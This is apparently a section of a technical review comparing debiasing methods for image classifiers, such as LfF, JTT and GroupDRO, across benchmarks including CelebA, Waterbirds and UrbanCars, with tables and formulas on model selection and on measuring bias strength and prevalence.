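Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, varied the strength of a single bias and kept the rest of the experiment the same. On Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy in per cent was:

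| Bias-conflicting images in training | Standard training | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.6 | 62.0 |
| 1% | 49.9 | 76.2 |
| 2% | 66.8 | 82.6 |
| 5% | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 92.8 | 90.8 |

The strength of the correlation does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. LfF helped most when the correlation was strongest and did slight harm when it was weakest, which would predict better results on UrbanCars, with 5% conflicting images per bias, than on Biased MNIST, with 30%. But LfF did worse on UrbanCars.

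The effect of correlation strength can change when a dataset has several biases. On Biased MNIST, LfF scored almost 15 points above standard training in 2021, with 70% correlations, but almost 19 points below it in *Partition-and-Debias*, with 95% correlations. This is likely because LfF replaces one shortcut with another, as it did on Multi-Color MNIST. With 70% correlations, each of the other biases conflicts with the label in 30% of the images LfF gives more weight, so it is a poor substitute for the first shortcut. With 95% correlations, it conflicts in only 5% of them and is almost as good a shortcut as the first.

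The two experiments also used different networks, so the reversal may not be due to the correlations alone. Still, the 2021 ranking of LfF and standard training did not hold on a harder version of the same data.

### The network

The network affects which biases do harm. Biased MNIST contains seven biases, but the main comparison in the 2021 experiments was closer to a test of six because the small convolutional network could hardly use digit position. Accuracy was only 2.2 to 8.7 points higher on digits in their usual position than on the others. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that gave the network information about position, the difference rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

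Shrestha and colleagues suggested that networks designed to use no more computation than a task needs might avoid some biases. Their later method, OccamNet, scored 13 points higher than standard training in the test with 95% correlations. That gain came largely from changing the architecture, which neither side of the explicit/implicit debate had considered much.

LfF's accuracy also depends on the choice of its first, biased network. Lee and colleagues tested this on BFFHQ, a collection of face photographs in which age is the class and gender is the bias. They replaced the biased ResNet-18 with a simple three-layer network and kept a ResNet-18 as the second network, which raised LfF's unbiased accuracy from 73.4% to 80.5%. The smaller network relied more on the bias, so its errors more accurately identified the images that conflict with the bias.

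Studies also differ in pretraining. In the experiments that Lee and colleagues surveyed, LfF started from ImageNet weights on CelebA, while a later method based on LfF started from random weights on BFFHQ. A pretrained network may already recognise the intended feature well, which makes any remaining bias easier to outweigh.

### Can the ranking change under the same protocol?

It can, even with one bias. Lee and colleagues compared LfF with two explicit methods, Learning Not to Learn and EnD, which uses bias labels to separate bias information from class information inside the network. They ran every method five times and chose the settings in the same way. Unbiased accuracy in per cent was:

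| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | BFFHQ, 5% conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.9 | 89.4 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 46.8 | 90.4 |
| EnD | 57.9 | 88.4 |
| LfF | 76.2 | 78.6 |

LfF won by 18 points on the digits and lost by 10 to 12 on the faces. None of the study's nine methods, which included standard training, was best on every data set and at every strength of correlation. But the study left out GroupDRO and upweighting, the explicit methods that had done best on CelebA, so it is a weak test of explicit methods as a whole.

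The ranking of methods can also depend on the accuracy measure. On Waterbirds with 5% conflicting images, LfF classified 67.8% of the conflicting test images correctly, compared with 55.9% for standard training. But LfF's unbiased accuracy, which also includes the aligned images, was lower, at 65.8% compared with 73.2%. Reporting only worst-group accuracy, or only accuracy on conflicting images, can hide this kind of loss.

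### Choosing a model with Acc(α)

Every method has settings to choose, and the choice depends on how much each group counts in validation. To study this, Shrestha and colleagues defined

Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α A_g / Σ_g p_g^α,

where p_g is the share of the data in group g and A_g is the model's accuracy on that group. With α = 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, so the result is ordinary average accuracy. With α = 0, all groups count equally, which gives unbiased accuracy. A negative α gives small groups the most weight, and an α above 1 exaggerates the original imbalance.

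The effect is easy to see on CelebA. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Shrestha and colleagues reported for each group, with shares of 42.5% for non-blond women, 42.5% for non-blond men, 14.14% for blond women and 0.86% for blond men:

| Method | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.1 | 80.3 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| GroupDRO | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
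| Spectral decoupling | 75.3 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 92.4 |

At α = −1, blond men have 91% of the total weight and GroupDRO clearly performs best. At α = 0, GroupDRO and spectral decoupling perform equally well. At α = 1, standard training performs best, so a developer who selected models by average accuracy would choose the one that misclassifies most blond men.

Shrestha and colleagues used the formula to choose each method's settings. They trained nine models per method, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, and picked the best by validation accuracy at each of seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for GroupDRO, upweighting and RUBi, and least for Learning Not to Learn and IRM. LfF's accuracy varied widely on blond men and on the other groups.

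An explicit method's advantage on CelebA depends on a validation set in which blond men have enough influence. This is a smaller problem for a developer with full annotations, who can compute Acc(0) from any validation set that includes every group, but when there are many biases, some groups will be missing from the set.

### Settings that do not transfer

The original LfF experiments set q, which Shrestha and colleagues call γ, to 0.7. On CelebA, this value gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other three groups, and Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published results. They tried five values from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.1 gave the best unbiased accuracy. When the first network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.05, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by 0.12 if q is 0.7 and by 0.74 if q is 0.1. With the lower value, the first network therefore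 learns much more from the conflicting images and becomes less biased.

Li and colleagues kept q at 0.7 on UrbanCars, so LfF might have done better there with more tuning. We can't tell how much better, because a less biased first network could also be worse at finding the conflicting images.

JTT is just as sensitive. On UrbanCars, the 40 to 60 epochs that worked best on Waterbirds left a joint gap of 67.9 to 70.5 points, about the same as standard training, while a single epoch reduced it to about 40. Anyone who reused the Waterbirds settings would have concluded that JTT has no effect on images that conflict with both biases.

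On CelebA, spectral decoupling benefited from values that differ between blond and non-blond faces. Shrestha and colleagues took these values from the method's original paper and tuned only the strength of the penalty. They note that it is unclear how to choose such values for a task with many classes, such as GQA-OOD. Li and colleagues had to reduce the penalty from 0.1 on UrbanCars to 0.0001 on ImageNet, where the larger value gave poor results.

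GroupDRO usually needs strong regularisation, but this did not help on Biased MNIST, where almost every method did best with a learning rate of 0.001 and a very weak weight decay of 0.00001. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that several biases give a network several easy ways to predict the class, and that the most accurate settings were those suited to exploiting them. If so, the usual advice for tuning GroupDRO on one bias may not apply when there are seven.

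### Validation labels in implicit methods

Many implicit methods depend on bias annotations for tuning. JTT, for example, fell from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA without them. In the UrbanCars comparison, the implicit methods had validation labels for both biases, while explicit methods with one annotated bias had labels for only that one, and so had less information about the other.

Papers often don't report how they chose their settings or final model. Lee and colleagues examined four earlier debiasing studies and found that three, including the one that introduced LfF, left this out. The fourth used a validation set with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, which requires knowing the group each image belongs to.

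As an alternative, Lee and colleagues proposed the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on aligned images (a) and accuracy on conflicting images (c):

AC = 2ac / (a + c).

The AC score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on images that align with the bias and its accuracy on images that conflict with it, so it is low if either accuracy is low. Suppose 5% of the validation images conflict with the bias. A model with 99% accuracy on aligned images and 20% on conflicting ones has an average accuracy of 95.1% but an AC score of 33.3%. A model with accuracies of 85% and 75% has a lower average, 84.5%, but a higher AC score, 79.7%.

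Lee and colleagues tuned all nine methods by each criterion. On Waterbirds with 5% conflicting images, tuning by the AC score raised mean accuracy on conflicting test images from 42.8% to 61.1%, and mean unbiased accuracy from 66.3% to 72.6%. These gains are as large as many that papers attribute to new methods. On Colored MNIST with 20% conflicting images, the choice of criterion made almost no difference.

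The AC score works with a random sample of the training data, but someone still has to annotate that sample. In 1,000 validation images with one bias of this strength, about 50 will conflict with it, so the accuracy on conflicting images has a standard error of up to 7 points. With two independent biases of this strength, only two or three images will conflict with both.

A few recent methods select models without any bias annotations. SAGE, for example, uses its synthetic validation set, and on CelebA it did far better than JTT and LfF did without validation labels. But CelebA has one designated bias, and a synthetic validation set can only balance the biases that the clustering has found. If the clustering missed the object bias in UrbanCars, the selected model could score well in validation and still rely on the object.

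### Are the benchmark biases realistic?

Each group criticised the data sets that earlier studies used. Shrestha and colleagues thought CelebA and Colored MNIST were too simple because each has a single designated bias. Li and colleagues considered the shortcuts in multi-bias data sets based on MNIST unrealistic, and Kim and colleagues wanted real photographs instead of the pasted images in UrbanCars. But the correlations in Kim and colleagues' own data set, MultiCelebA, are also artificially strong.

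Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that biases in real data are usually weaker than in benchmarks and affect fewer images. To measure the strength of a bias, they compare the class proportions in the whole data set with those among images that have a particular value a of the bias variable b:

ρ_a = Σ_y P(y) ln [ P(y) / P(y | b = a) ].

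They call this the magnitude of the bias, and it is zero if the value gives no information about the class. In UrbanCars, half of all cars are urban, compared with 95% of those on urban backgrounds, so the magnitude is 0.83. It is the same for country backgrounds. In CelebA, the same formula gives about 0.18 for men, because being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, but only about 0.03 for women, because being a woman is weak evidence about whether someone is blond.

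The prevalence of a bias is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the usual benchmarks. It was only 0.08 in COCO, where skateboards correlate with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk ratings in which race correlates with the rating. Most photographs in COCO have no skateboard, and its absence is almost no help in predicting gender, so Kuang and colleagues call those photographs bias-neutral rather than bias-aligned or bias-conflicting.

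They also show why high prevalence should be unusual. Both values of a two-valued bias can predict the class almost perfectly only if each value is about as common as the class it predicts. If half the people in a collection are men but only 8% of the photographs show a skateboard, the absence of a skateboard can't be strong evidence that the person is a woman. Benchmark designers make these proportions match, which rarely happens by chance.

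The share of images that carry a bias matters most for implicit methods. Kuang and colleagues found that existing implicit methods fail when this share is low. A plausible reason is that a reference model can't classify bias-neutral images by the bias, so it has to learn something about the intended feature, and its errors then include many images that are difficult for other reasons. The watermark in ImageNet is a natural example of a low-prevalence bias, since it mainly helps with one class in 1,000. LfF, JTT and DebiAN hardly changed the networks' response to it.

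However, a low prevalence doesn't make a bias harmless, and Kuang and colleagues note that models still pick up such biases. Their figures describe one attribute at a time, and real data may have many others. If a dataset had ten independent biases with a prevalence of 0.08 each, about 57% of the images would be affected by at least one. In Biased MNIST, UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, every image has a usual or an unusual value for every bias, so these datasets don't resemble such data.
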